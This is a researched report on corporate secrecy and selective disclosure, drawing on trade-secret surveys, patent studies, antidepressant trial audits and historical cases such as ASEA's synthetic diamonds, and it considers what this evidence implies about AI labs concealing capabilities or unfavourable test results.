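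Among software publishers that do R&D, the figures were 45% for trade secrets and 16% for patents. The gap was even wider in finance and insurance, at 80% and 6%. Among all R&D companies, both methods had become slightly less popular since 2018, when the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics put them at 52% and 31%. The figures therefore don't suggest that the rise in secrecy between 1983 and 1994 was continuing.

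The National Science Board's *Intellectual Property Measures in Context* (2026) still describes American companies, including those that do R&D, as rating trade secrets above patents. It relies on 2022 figures because the 2023 survey left out the intellectual property questions. Its tables group companies by conventional industry, such as software publishing or computer systems design, so AI developers are not listed separately.

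New companies may differ from the large manufacturers in the early surveys. A start-up often has no sales network or factory, and a patent may be the easiest asset to show an investor. Levine and Sichelman (2018), in *Why Do Startups Use Trade Secrets?*, published the first data on American start-ups in software, biotechnology, medical devices and hardware. They found that use of trade secrets varied widely, so an average for "technology firms" would be a poor guide to any one of them.

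### How far to trust the answers

Two managers can see the same facts and give different scores, because a 4 or a 6 has no fixed meaning. Levin and colleagues found substantial disagreement even within industries. One manager they contacted about air and gas compressors asked whether they meant large, medium or small ones, because he considered the technologies fundamentally different. They asked him to note where his answers varied by size, and he returned the questionnaire with no notes. The percentages in the 1994 survey are easier to interpret, but managers still had to decide when a mechanism had been "effective".

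Secrecy is also hard to study by questionnaire. Searle notes that firms are often reluctant to describe their trade secret strategy, or even to admit that they have trade secrets, in case competitors learn something. About half of the eligible labs did not answer the Carnegie Mellon survey. If the most secretive firms were the least likely to reply, the results understate how much firms rely on secrecy.

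The surveys may also overstate technical secrecy because a trade secret need not be technical. Customer lists and bid details can qualify, so a company that calls trade secrets very important may have no unusual technology. Firms may also keep information secret without calling it a trade secret. In 2021, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry*, 7% of American companies used trade secrets, but 14% used nondisclosure agreements or noncompete clauses, which restrict what staff can reveal or where they can work next.

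Another problem is that the 1994 survey counts innovations without weighting them by value. Cohen and colleagues warned that secrecy or patents might protect only 10% of a firm's innovations while those account for 90% of the total value. A survey of AI labs would have the same problem. A lab that announced 99 minor improvements and hid a system able to do most of its research could truthfully report that it had used secrecy for 1% of its advances.

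### Hiding how an advance works and hiding that it exists

The surveys use "secrecy" to mean both hiding how an advance works and hiding that it exists. Searle's first example of a trade secret is the formula for Coca-Cola, where the product is well known and only the formula is hidden. Levin and colleagues recognised the difference when they wrote that firms may avoid patenting a process so as not to disclose "either the fact or the details of an innovation", but their questionnaire did not separate the two, and neither did the later ones.

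Two managers could both tell the Carnegie Mellon researchers that secrecy protected an innovation. One company might have advertised its new adhesive in every trade magazine but kept the recipe secret, while the other might have halved its production costs and told nobody. The survey counts both answers the same way, though outsiders had no chance to react to the second innovation.

For products, most of the secrecy that managers reported must concern methods, because a firm cannot sell something that no customer has heard of. For processes, a firm can hide both the method and the existence of the innovation. Rivals may still get a hint, such as a sudden price cut, without learning the method. The surveys therefore make it plausible that firms often conceal the existence of process innovations, but they don't measure how often.

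The surveys also leave out much of the secrecy before a product's launch. Cohen and colleagues noted that firms typically want to keep most inventions secret at some point in their development. They assumed that managers would ignore this routine secrecy and count only innovations for which secrecy had played a significant part. That makes sense in a study of how firms protect profits, but the months before an announcement also matter to anyone who relies on public milestones, because they are part of the internal-public lag.

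Some firms told Cohen and colleagues that they publish part of an invention to stop others from patenting it, while keeping other parts secret. Outsiders would learn from such a publication that the firm is working in an area, but perhaps not how far it has got.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows why the surveys' percentages do not apply to AI capabilities. The company published the proof but kept the model in-house. A manager there could fairly have told the Carnegie Mellon researchers that secrecy was protecting the firm's advantage, and the survey would have recorded a secret innovation even though the public already knew about the capability. The 51% for product or process innovations is therefore not the chance that a lab is hiding what its models can do.

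The surveys do support the narrower conclusion that AI labs are likely to guard training methods that competitors could copy, and to rely on secrecy especially for techniques they use only in their own work. But we can infer almost nothing from managers' ratings of secrecy against patents about whether labs also conceal the abilities these methods produce.

A more useful survey would ask, for each major advance, when staff first saw the new ability and when anyone outside the company learned of it. It would also have to ask about advances the company had not yet disclosed, but a lab hiding one would have a good reason to leave that question blank.

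## What patent and publication records show firms actually do

Survey answers depend on what managers remember and will admit, whereas patents and scientific papers are evidence of what firms disclosed. They are most informative when a new law or technology makes secrecy easier or harder for only some firms, because economists can then compare those firms with the rest. Patents and papers mainly explain how something works, so the studies are mostly about whether firms hide their methods.

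### A choice between publication and secrecy

The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required it to publish applications filed from 29 November 2000 within 18 months of the first filing. Patents took about 38 months to grant, so this brought disclosure forward by some 20 months. Opponents, including 26 Nobel laureates, warned that the law would harm small American inventors. Congress therefore let applicants opt out if they were not also seeking a patent abroad, where publication after 18 months was already normal.

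The economists Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde examined the 1.81 million applications filed from 1996 to 2005 that had led to patents by mid-2012. About half of the applicants also sought foreign patents, so they could not keep their applications secret. Of those who could, only about 15% did. Small American inventors, for whom Congress had created the exception, chose secrecy about as often as large American companies (16.9% and 16.4%). The share choosing secrecy was about 19% in computing and communications and 8% in chemicals.

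Graham and Hegde concluded that inventors were least likely to choose secrecy for their most important inventions. Over ten years, later patents cited those kept secret until grant 7.8 times on average and the published US-only ones 11 times. Of the 198 small-inventor patents in the top 1% by citations, only one had stayed secret until grant. But citations measure how much other inventors used a patent. Another measure is whether the owner paid the fees that keep it in force, and large companies paid them more often for patents that had been secret until grant.

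| US-only patents filed in 2001 | Large US companies, secret until grant | Large US companies, published at 18 months | Small US inventors, secret until grant | Small US inventors, published at 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average citations in ten years | 9.0 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 14.5 |
| Owner paid the fee due 7.5 years after grant | 86% | 76% | 62% | 66% |

Graham and Hegde also examined renewals by field. Excluding small American inventors, computing and communications was the only field in which renewed patents were more likely to have started out secret. The conclusion that inventors reserve secrecy for their least valuable patents therefore holds for small inventors, but probably not for large computing companies, which are more like AI labs.

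Ouellette (2012), in *Patent Publication & Default Rules*, questioned whether the 85% had chosen to disclose, because the patent office published every application unless the applicant opted out. She guessed that more applicants would pick secrecy if the office made everyone state a preference, and that small inventors might not know they could opt out. Graham and Hegde later answered that the application form displayed the option prominently, that opting out took little more than a signature, and that most applicants used a patent attorney or agent who knew the rules. The share of all applications for which applicants chose secrecy also fell, from about 8% in 2001 to 6.5% in 2005, while the office was making the option easier to see.

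Inertia is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 85%. But publication also gave patentees a provisional right to claim royalties from the publication date, and some applicants may have accepted disclosure to get that right.

A more serious limitation is that everyone in the data had already decided to patent, which meant disclosing the invention eventually. They were choosing only whether to disclose it about 20 months sooner. Inventions that firms never tried to patent do not appear, and Graham and Hegde acknowledged that their data could not measure the value of secrecy in general. Even inventors who chose publication kept their applications secret for up to 18 months, which Ouellette thought too long for researchers who want to learn about cutting-edge technology.

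### When the law made secrets safer

If firms treat secrecy and patents as alternatives, they should patent less when the law protects secrets better. Economists can test this because most American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law, at different times from 1981 onwards. The Act helped firms defend secrets in court, for example by making it unlawful to acquire a secret by improper means, even if nobody had used it.

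Png (2017), in *Secrecy and Patents*, followed 793 companies from 1984 to 1999 and measured how much the Uniform Trade Secrets Act had strengthened protection in the states where each did its research. The average increase in protection was associated with 38.6% fewer patent applications a year later. The effect faded to about 6% by the fifth year, when it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Png argues that firms can quickly switch an existing invention from patenting to secrecy, but that stronger protection also encourages them to launch more products, which eventually lead to new patents.

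The 38.6% fall in patenting depends heavily on the statistical method. States might have adopted the Act for reasons connected with local industry, so Png used the timing of three unrelated model laws, on the definition of death, federal liens and fraudulent transfers, to isolate adoptions that had nothing to do with innovation. Without this step, the fall was only about 7% and could have been due to chance. Png preferred the larger estimate, but it gives most weight to companies in states that passed the laws close together, such as Illinois, and less to those in California. The study is reasonable evidence that firms patent less when secrets are better protected, but weak evidence of the size of the effect.

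Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, used the same law to study which inventions drop out of the patent record. They sorted 1.45 million patents by whether they covered a process or only a product. They then measured how patenting within the same technology class changed after each state adopted the Act, relative to other states.

The most direct evidence that firms withhold what they can keep hidden is that process patents fell more than product patents when legal protection increased. On a scale of protection from 0 to 1, a full-point increase reduced process patents by 11.9%. Product patents fell by 1.4%, too little to distinguish from no change. Adopting the Act raised protection by 0.42 points on average, so a typical state lost about 5% of its process patents. Another statistical model gave larger falls for both types, with process patents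 falling about three times as much as product patents.

Ganglmair and Reimers left out patents whose American inventors and owners were in different states, because they needed to match each patent to one state's law. Their sample therefore has too few large firms, and among the large firms it includes, the shift away from process patents was smaller and only marginally significant. The shift was also close to zero in complex technologies such as semiconductors and telecommunications, where firms usually combine patents with secrecy. A big AI lab might therefore respond less than these averages suggest.

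### When researchers cannot move to a rival

Firms also lose secrets when employees leave. In 1994, an American court barred William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager, from starting a new job at Quaker, a competing sports drink company, until the following May, even though he had no contract forbidding the move. The court accepted PepsiCo's argument that he could not do the job without relying on its secrets, even if he meant to keep them. Lawyers call this the inevitable disclosure doctrine, and courts in several other states later adopted it.

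In *Trade secrets and innovation* (2018), Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay compared inventors in those states with inventors elsewhere, before and after the rulings, using records of about 354,000 people from 1976 to 2003. Patents per inventor, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by 4–6% over the next two to four years. In Illinois, where the PepsiCo case took place, the fall was about 7% compared with other Midwestern states.

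Ouellette (2018), in *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine*, cautioned that "innovation" in the study means citation-weighted patent counts, which would fall whether inventors had fewer good ideas or their employers disclosed fewer of them. Contigiani and colleagues thought that a switch to secrecy explained only part of the effect, because it persisted among inventions for which such a switch was unlikely. They put more weight on the inventors' motives. A good patent helps an inventor attract other employers, so people who cannot easily move have less reason to produce one.

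If that is right, researchers who hope to change jobs push their employer towards openness, and anything that ties them to the firm weakens that pressure. But the evidence on the doctrine is mixed. Png notes that other studies found it associated with more or less patenting, depending on the sample and how they coded the rulings.

### Counting secrets directly

These studies all infer secrecy from missing patents. *Keeping Invention Confidential* (Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, 2025) instead counts secrets directly, using records from hydraulic fracturing, in which companies extract oil and gas by pumping fluid into a well at high pressure to crack the rock. Most states where these companies operate make them publish the fluid's ingredients but let them withhold trade secrets. In the seven states studied, companies had to justify each trade secret claim to a regulator. The public record therefore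 shows which wells contain a secret ingredient and roughly what the ingredient is for, but not what it is.

In May 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gave companies new ways to sue over stolen secrets. It made the most difference in Arkansas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania, where state law had been weakest. The share of wells with at least one secret ingredient rose from 25% to 73% in those states and from 47% to 77% in the other four. After adjusting for differences between companies and locations, Cunningham and Kapacinskaite estimate that the increase was 22 percentage points larger in the three weaker states. This difference was greater where many competitors worked nearby, and for customers who provided little of the fracturing company's business, whom it presumably trusted less.

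The companies do not seem to have replaced patents with secrecy. Most had few patents, and those that did patent increased their use of secret ingredients more than the rest. They also introduced more new ingredients that they disclosed. Wells with secret ingredients were more productive on average, which suggests the secrets had some value. So when secrecy becomes safer, the number of secrets can rise sharply without any fall in visible innovation, and someone watching only patents would miss the change.

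Because the ingredients are secret, Cunningham and Kapacinskaite could not rule out that some companies had relabelled ingredients they used to disclose. They thought this unlikely, because a senior employee had to sign a statement that the company had not disclosed the ingredient before. The study also covers only one industry, and its main comparison relies on three states with 11% of the wells.

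### How chemists lost their secrets

*Innovation without Patents* (Moser 2012) uses the catalogues of nineteenth-century world's fairs, which list inventions whether or not anyone had patented them. At the 1851 fair in London, 89% of British exhibits had no patent. Differences between British and American patent law had little effect on whether inventors patented, but patenting varied widely between industries. Inventors relied on patents mostly where secrecy was hard to keep because rivals could take a product apart and see how it worked.

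In 1851, people could learn a machine's design by inspecting it, but a chemist could sell a dye or a medicine with little fear that a rival would work out the recipe. Over the following decades, the periodic table and other advances in chemistry made substances easier to analyse. Moser's figures for American exhibits show that chemists began to patent more, while machine makers' use of patents barely changed.

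| Share of American exhibits with a patent | 1851 | 1876 | 1893 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 0% | 3.6% | 19.0% | 18.9% |
| Manufacturing machinery | 43.8% | 44.0% | 49.4% | 47.1% |

Some of these percentages are based on small samples, with only 32 chemical exhibits in 1851 and 34 machines in 1915. But Png also points out that the periodic table also made chemical inventions easier to describe in a patent. Chemists may therefore have patented more because patents had become more useful, and not only because secrecy had become less useful. Most chemists still did not patent their inventions in 1915.

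The fairs also show that a missing patent is poor evidence that the public did not know of an advance. Every unpatented exhibit was on public display, so visitors could see what the inventor had achieved, even if they could not tell how. Inventions whose existence was secret would never have reached a fair, so Moser's data cannot show how many there were.

### What companies publish about their science

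A company that publishes a scientific paper gets no exclusive rights in return, unlike one that patents an invention. The American Economic Association's *The risk of research* explains that patents can protect the products that come from research but usually not the findings themselves, so rivals can use what they read. American businesses invested $337 billion in research and development in 2018, but only a fifth of it went to research.

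Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied 800,000 papers that American public companies published between 1980 and 2015. They looked at which patents cited the papers to see who had used each company's science. A citation in the company's own patent suggests that the research helped its inventors, and one in a competitor's patent suggests that the research leaked. Companies produced more papers when they used the results themselves and fewer when rivals did. In an earlier draft (2020), they reported that both kinds of citation had become more common, but citations by rivals had grown faster.

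Arora and colleagues treat papers as a measure of research, so they conclude that companies do less science when rivals benefit from it. The same numbers would appear if companies did just as much science but published less of it. Publications per company fell over the period while patents per company rose. This makes a general retreat into secrecy less likely, but a firm could still have patented its products and stopped publishing the science behind them. A drop in an AI lab's publications could likewise mean less research or more secrecy, though secrecy would be the more natural explanation because labs are so active in research.

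Competition also seems to matter in older data. *Fact of the Week* (2021), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, summarises research on the rise of science in American companies, which found that firms in concentrated industries published 3.5 times as much as those in competitive ones. A firm with few rivals has less to lose by publishing. But the figure is only a correlation, and ITIF attributes the difference to larger firms being better able to afford research.

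Companies may also publish to attract investors and business partners. Graham and Hegde suggested this as one reason small inventors disclosed their best patent applications early, since small firms often need outside help to bring an invention to market, but their data could not test the idea. A 2018 study by Hegde and Hong Luo, which Ganglmair and Reimers cite, offers some support, showing that earlier publication of applications reduced licensing delays. That study is about licensees, who need to understand a method before they pay for it, and investors may settle for less detail.

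### Why managers favour secrecy while most patentees disclose

Graham and Hegde's 85% figure can be consistent with the surveys, in which managers usually rate secrecy above patents. The surveys cover all of a firm's innovations, while patent data cover only those for which the firm has already accepted disclosure. A company could seek patents on few of its inventions and still choose early publication for every application it filed. A 1986 survey by Edwin Mansfield, as Ganglmair and Reimers report it, suggests that firms kept about one in three patentable inventions secret when they had a choice.

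Ganglmair and Reimers also mention David Angenendt's finding that applicants made fewer claims per patent when the law protected trade secrets better. Each patent might then disclose less, even though the number of patents would not fall.

Firms seem to disclose what rivals will see or copy anyway and conceal what can stay hidden, which is the explanation that best fits both the surveys and the records. Machine makers patented designs that anyone could inspect, and chemists also turned to patents once rivals could analyse their products. When the law gave trade secrets stronger protection, firms cut back on patenting processes much more than products. Managers likewise rated disclosure as a bigger drawback of patents for processes than for products. The explanation fits scientific papers less well, because companies publish results that rivals might never have learned otherwise. Those companies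 must expect some other benefit that outweighs the help they give competitors.

Customers and competitors can test what a publicly sold AI model can do, so in that respect it is more like one of the machines, but its training methods are more like a chemist's recipe in 1851.

Governments can also keep inventions out of the public record. During the Second World War, the US patent office imposed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications and lifted them together when the war ended. Gross (2023) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that affected firms moved their patenting into other fields. Someone following published patents at the time could have concluded that little was happening in a field when the government had restricted it because the work was too important to share.

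## What audits of clinical trials show about suppressed results

Nobody has a list of the inventions that firms left out of the patent record, but auditors can identify drug trials that went unpublished. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every trial it intends to use as evidence, so an auditor can check the FDA's list against the medical journals.

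These audits measure publication bias, the distortion that arises when a study's results affect whether it gets published. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) traces the idea to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who called it the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Rosenthal's worst case was a journal filled with the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in researchers' drawers.

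The FDA's records are hard to manipulate. Before a trial, the company files a plan that names the method of analysis and the primary outcome, which is the measurement that will decide whether the drug worked. Afterwards it must report the result by that method and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalyse. This prevents a company with a disappointing result from switching to a more flattering measure or omitting the trial, as it can when publishing in journals.

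### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Rosenthal also co-wrote the best-known audit, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008), which examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched databases and reference lists for a published article on each trial, then asked the companies, if necessary by certified letter. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable, for example because the drug missed its primary outcome but succeeded on several secondary ones.

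| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgement | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| All | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) looked positive, but the true share was 51%. Later accounts sometimes misreport these counts. In *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, Ioannidis (2008) gives the number of unpublished trials as 26 instead of the original's 23, and writes that one in three of the trials without a positive result was published as negative, when only three of the 36 were.

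In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive but the FDA had not judged positive, the drug had not done significantly better than placebo on the primary outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two reported it but gave more prominence to a more favourable one.

Turner and colleagues also calculated how much the journals exaggerated the drugs' benefits, using effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the treated and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effect size was 0.31 across all 74 trials. For the published trials alone, it was 0.37 using the FDA's figures and 0.41 using the journals' figures. Missing trials therefore account for about 0.06 of the 0.10 inflation, and favourable write-ups for about 0.04. An auditor who only counted missing trials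 would have overlooked about 40% of the inflation.

Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined all its trials, but the journals exaggerated the effect by 11% to 69%, depending on the drug.

Turner and colleagues did not know why any particular trial went unpublished. Companies may never have submitted the articles, or editors may have rejected them. They also counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared only in articles covering several trials at once. But trial size does not explain the pattern, since published and unpublished trials had similar numbers of patients.

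Even the FDA's list has gaps. Ioannidis pointed out that the audit covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out those that failed, whose trials were presumably worse. Public access to the list was also limited, and for eight of the 12 drugs the researchers relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests. The FDA has since opened more of its files, and in July 2025 it published over 200 letters asking companies to fix problems before it would approve their drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. But Eva Temkin of the law firm Arnold & Porter argued in June 2026 that publishing such letters for unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own regulations, as RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law* reports.

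### Whether newer drugs did better

Turner repeated the audit with a new team. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, took 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. They called a trial transparently reported if a journal article agreed with the FDA's judgement. All 15 positive trials met that standard, and so did 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). In the older group the share was 11% of negative trials. (The update counts these as 4 of 37, slightly different from the 3 of 36 in the original paper.)

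Journals inflated the effect size by 0.10 for the older drugs and 0.05 for the newer ones. Because the newer drugs also had smaller effects, the relative exaggeration fell less, from about a third to about a fifth. In a second analysis limited to doses the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation disappeared, but approved doses tend to be those that did well in trials, so this analysis leaves out many of the unfavorable results.

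Six of the eight negative trials were never published. A single article pooled the other two, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, and used a different method from the one planned to handle patients who dropped out. The pooled result was positive, and readers had to reach the fifth page of the results section to learn that neither trial had succeeded alone.

The improvement also varied by drug. Journals carried accurate accounts of all 14 trials of the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, including five negative ones. None of the five negative trials of vilazodone was published. A company probably decides once how to publish all its trials of a drug, so the rise from 11% to 47% depends on the choices of only a few companies.

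### How much of the improvement came from registration

Between the two groups of drugs, it became much harder to run a trial in secret. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004, leading medical journals announced that they would accept only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 law then made registration compulsory for many trials. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, registration is due within 21 days after the first patient enrols, and a summary of results is due within 12 months after the trial's main completion date.

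The 2022 audit's list of trials suggests that registration helped. It gives registry numbers for eight of the 15 negative trials, and all eight were published, six of them transparently. Only one of the seven trials without a listed number was published. Registration did not stop the company from presenting the two pooled desvenlafaxine trials favourably, though, as both had registry numbers.

This comparison has weaknesses, though. Once journals required registration, companies that planned to publish had to register, while other companies had less reason to. The intention to publish could therefore explain why a trial was both registered and published. Some unregistered trials may also simply be older.

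Turner and colleagues thought the new rules had probably played a major role, and they cite studies showing that bias also fell for heart and diabetes drugs after the 2007 law. But companies had other reasons to change. Lawsuits and critical research, including the 2008 audit, had drawn attention to hidden antidepressant trials, and practices that companies once considered normal had become embarrassing. The registration rules also applied to the whole industry at once, so there was no similar group of exempt companies for comparison.

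### Compliance and enforcement

Many sponsors, the companies and institutions responsible for trials, still ignore the law. The FDA estimated in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under it had no results on the register after the deadline. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for full reporting, cites an independent tracker's lower figure of 21.5%. It attributes the gap to the badly written law, which makes officials search each trial's files to decide whether the trial is covered.

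Results that do appear are often late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit.

The FDA has hardly used its enforcement powers, though the penalties are severe on paper. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (2025) puts the maximum at $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million for a year's delay. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices of noncompliance by July 2026, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. In October the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

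In March 2026 the FDA emailed reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. TranspariMED, which had suggested the idea, expects hundreds of missing results to appear, because similar reminders have worked in Europe. Others are sceptical, including Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania, who wants the agency to impose fines.

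According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, the law also exempts most of the more than 500,000 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, including phase 1 trials, which are usually the first tests of a drug in people.

A result can be missing without anyone having hidden it. The 29.6% includes universities and does not show how many of the missing results were unfavourable, although the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" when he announced the reminders. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that private-sector sponsors in France had posted results within three years for 69% of the trials they completed in 2021, compared with 21% for the public sector. Public hospitals and institutes usually have no drug to sell, and TranspariMED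 thinks that academics mostly lack a career incentive to write up treatments that did not work.

Companies also have a good record of completing and publishing some studies that the regulator specifically requests. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (2026) describes research on follow-up studies that the FDA requested when it approved a drug. Sponsors had completed them for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published the vast majority of the results. Turner's audits compare what happened to good and bad results from the same companies, so they are better evidence of selective disclosure than any overall rate of missing results.

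### The lorcainide trial

In 1980, doctors in Nottingham, England, finished a trial of lorcainide, a drug that suppresses abnormal heart rhythms. Such rhythms are common after a heart attack and often come before death, so cardiologists assumed that suppressing them would save lives. The researchers randomly assigned 48 heart attack patients to lorcainide and 47 to a placebo. The drug reduced serious rhythm disturbances, but nine of the patients on lorcainide died, compared with one on placebo. The results did not appear in a journal until 1993.

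The case is a standard example in arguments for publishing all trials. Iain Chalmers, who often used it himself, asked the senior investigator, John Hampton, what had happened. Hampton's account, which the James Lind Library published in 2015, describes no cover-up, though it is easy to assume that the manufacturer hid the deaths.

Hampton and his colleagues thought the deaths were due to chance. They had designed the trial to detect a change in heart rhythms and considered it too small to show an effect on deaths. About 10% of all the patients had died, roughly what they expected, and they saw no pattern in the causes. They were also following the sound rule of treating a difference that nobody set out to measure as an idea for another study.

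Their conclusion was more defensible than it looks now, because researchers who look at enough outcomes will sometimes see a result this unlikely by chance. Still, the signal was not trivial. If lorcainide had no effect on deaths, about 1.5% of such trials would have a split in deaths at least as uneven as nine to one, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small numbers.

Hampton's team did try to publish. *The Lancet* rejected the paper immediately, and so did two or three cardiology journals. The company dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial. Researchers had meanwhile become more interested in drugs that dissolve blood clots, and Hampton's team turned to those and forgot about the study. Somebody remembered it during a coffee break in 1993. The leading journals rejected it again, and a journal accepted it only after the team added "publication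 bias" to the title.

By then, other evidence had shown that drugs of this kind could kill. CAST, a large trial whose first results came out in 1989, found about one extra death for every 29 patients treated, according to Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion*. *Reporting bias in medical research* cites an estimate that the drugs killed more Americans than died in combat in wars such as Korea or Vietnam.

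It is doubtful that publishing the Nottingham trial in 1980 would have prevented many of those deaths. Sensible Medicine's author, a cardiologist, suspects that readers would have blamed chance, just as the investigators did. More likely, publication would have helped by letting other researchers add the ten deaths to reviews that combined many small trials. A 1988 review of 14 trials found that the odds of early death were about a third higher with such drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second review in 1989 found a significant increase.

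But doctors were slow to stop using the drugs after the reviews of the late 1980s had shown them to be probably lethal, as Chalmers (2015) notes in *The true lorcainide story*. He thought that heeding those reviews would have prevented many deaths, even without the lorcainide data.

Hampton's account clears the manufacturer only of hiding this one trial, so the drug industry may still share the blame for the wider disaster. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Bennett Holman's argument that companies' financial interests heavily distorted research on these drugs.

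### What applies to AI labs

The audits are poor evidence about whether AI labs will announce their successes, because drug companies mostly hid failures. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials, but a drug company with a patent loses less by announcing a success than an AI lab whose rivals can copy its advance.

The audits are much better evidence about results that would embarrass a lab, such as a failed safety test. A lab can stay silent about such results, as in Dye's model, but it can also choose which results to emphasise after seeing them all. Turner and colleagues could detect this selective emphasis in drug trials because each company had told the FDA in advance what it would measure. Unless a lab files its test plans with somebody before testing, outsiders cannot tell whether it announced the benchmark it first chose.

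The audits also depended on a regulator that held the full record. Outsiders often have no list of the models an AI lab has trained or the tests it has run, so an auditor would have nothing to compare with the lab's publications. Reporting duties could create such a list, but it would be harder to keep complete than a register of trials. A trial involves patients, doctors and usually an ethics committee, and it has a clear start when the first patient enrols, whereas a lab's staff can test a model in an afternoon without telling anyone outside the lab. An exemption for early work, like the one for phase 1 trials, would do more damage in AI because some of the dangers begin before a model is released.

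The lorcainide case applies more directly to AI, because it does not depend on what a firm wants to hide. Staff testing a model's programming skills might notice that it occasionally does something alarming, decide with good reason that a few cases prove nothing, and move on when the next model arrives. A duty to post every result within a year, whether or not a journal wanted it, could have revealed the Nottingham deaths by 1981. A ban on concealing results would not have revealed them, since nobody was concealing them.

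## Histories of technical advances kept secret for years

Hidden successes, unlike drug trials, appear on no regulator's list, so the evidence on them comes from histories of single cases.

### ASEA's diamonds

In 1942, the Swedish electrical engineering firm ASEA began funding an inventor's attempt to make synthetic diamonds for industrial tools. The project was top secret and code-named Quintus, according to *140 years of ASEA* (Moglestue and Pease, 2023), a history in the magazine of ASEA's successor company. On 16 February 1953, a team under Erik Lundblad kept a mixture of iron and carbon at about 83,000 times atmospheric pressure for an hour. The team found at least 40 tiny crystals and sent four to Stockholm University, where X-ray analysis confirmed that they were diamond.

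Asplund (2015) explains in *The end of an era* that the team had put existing diamonds in the chamber to check the conditions. The team got a cleaner result on 24 May, when it succeeded without them, and succeeded again in November. ASEA still announced nothing, because it wanted to refine the process before publishing and patenting it. There was also some doubt whether anyone could patent a copy of a natural material.

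ASEA also thought it had no competitors. When the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, a pioneer of high-pressure research, visited Stockholm in 1951, he denied knowing of anyone else trying to make diamonds. In fact, he had been trying himself for years, and he had helped General Electric (GE) with a project that it restarted that year.

GE made its first diamonds in December 1954 and announced them in February 1955. Lundblad, of ASEA, read the news in a Swedish newspaper and described it as quite a shock. ASEA announced its own diamonds in a press release on 16 April, 26 months after first making them.

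GE and ASEA both disclosed that they could make synthetic diamonds long before they published their full methods. GE's scientists would not explain their method in detail, according to Time's *Synthetic Diamonds*. They published part of it later in 1955, but a US government secrecy order delayed the rest until 1960. ASEA also waited until 1960 to publish its details.

ASEA's silence may have hurt the company. It fought GE over access to markets for most of the following decade, and GE got the better outcome. But an early announcement could have attracted competitors. When the chairman of the diamond company De Beers heard GE's news, he decided that "De Beers must do it too", Time reported. De Beers later produced its own synthetic diamonds.

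Another firm may have made diamond before ASEA. Evans mentions in a footnote to *The Early History of Synthetic Diamond* that William Eversole of the American company Union Carbide used a low-pressure method to grow new diamond on a natural diamond seed a month before ASEA's success. The Italian Gemological Review's *An overview of the properties and detection methods of synthetic diamonds* (2017) dates this to 1952. ASEA was still the first to make diamond without a natural seed.

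### IBM and differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages from cash machines. In 1977, the US government adopted the resulting cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith, one of the designers, gave those reasons in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994).

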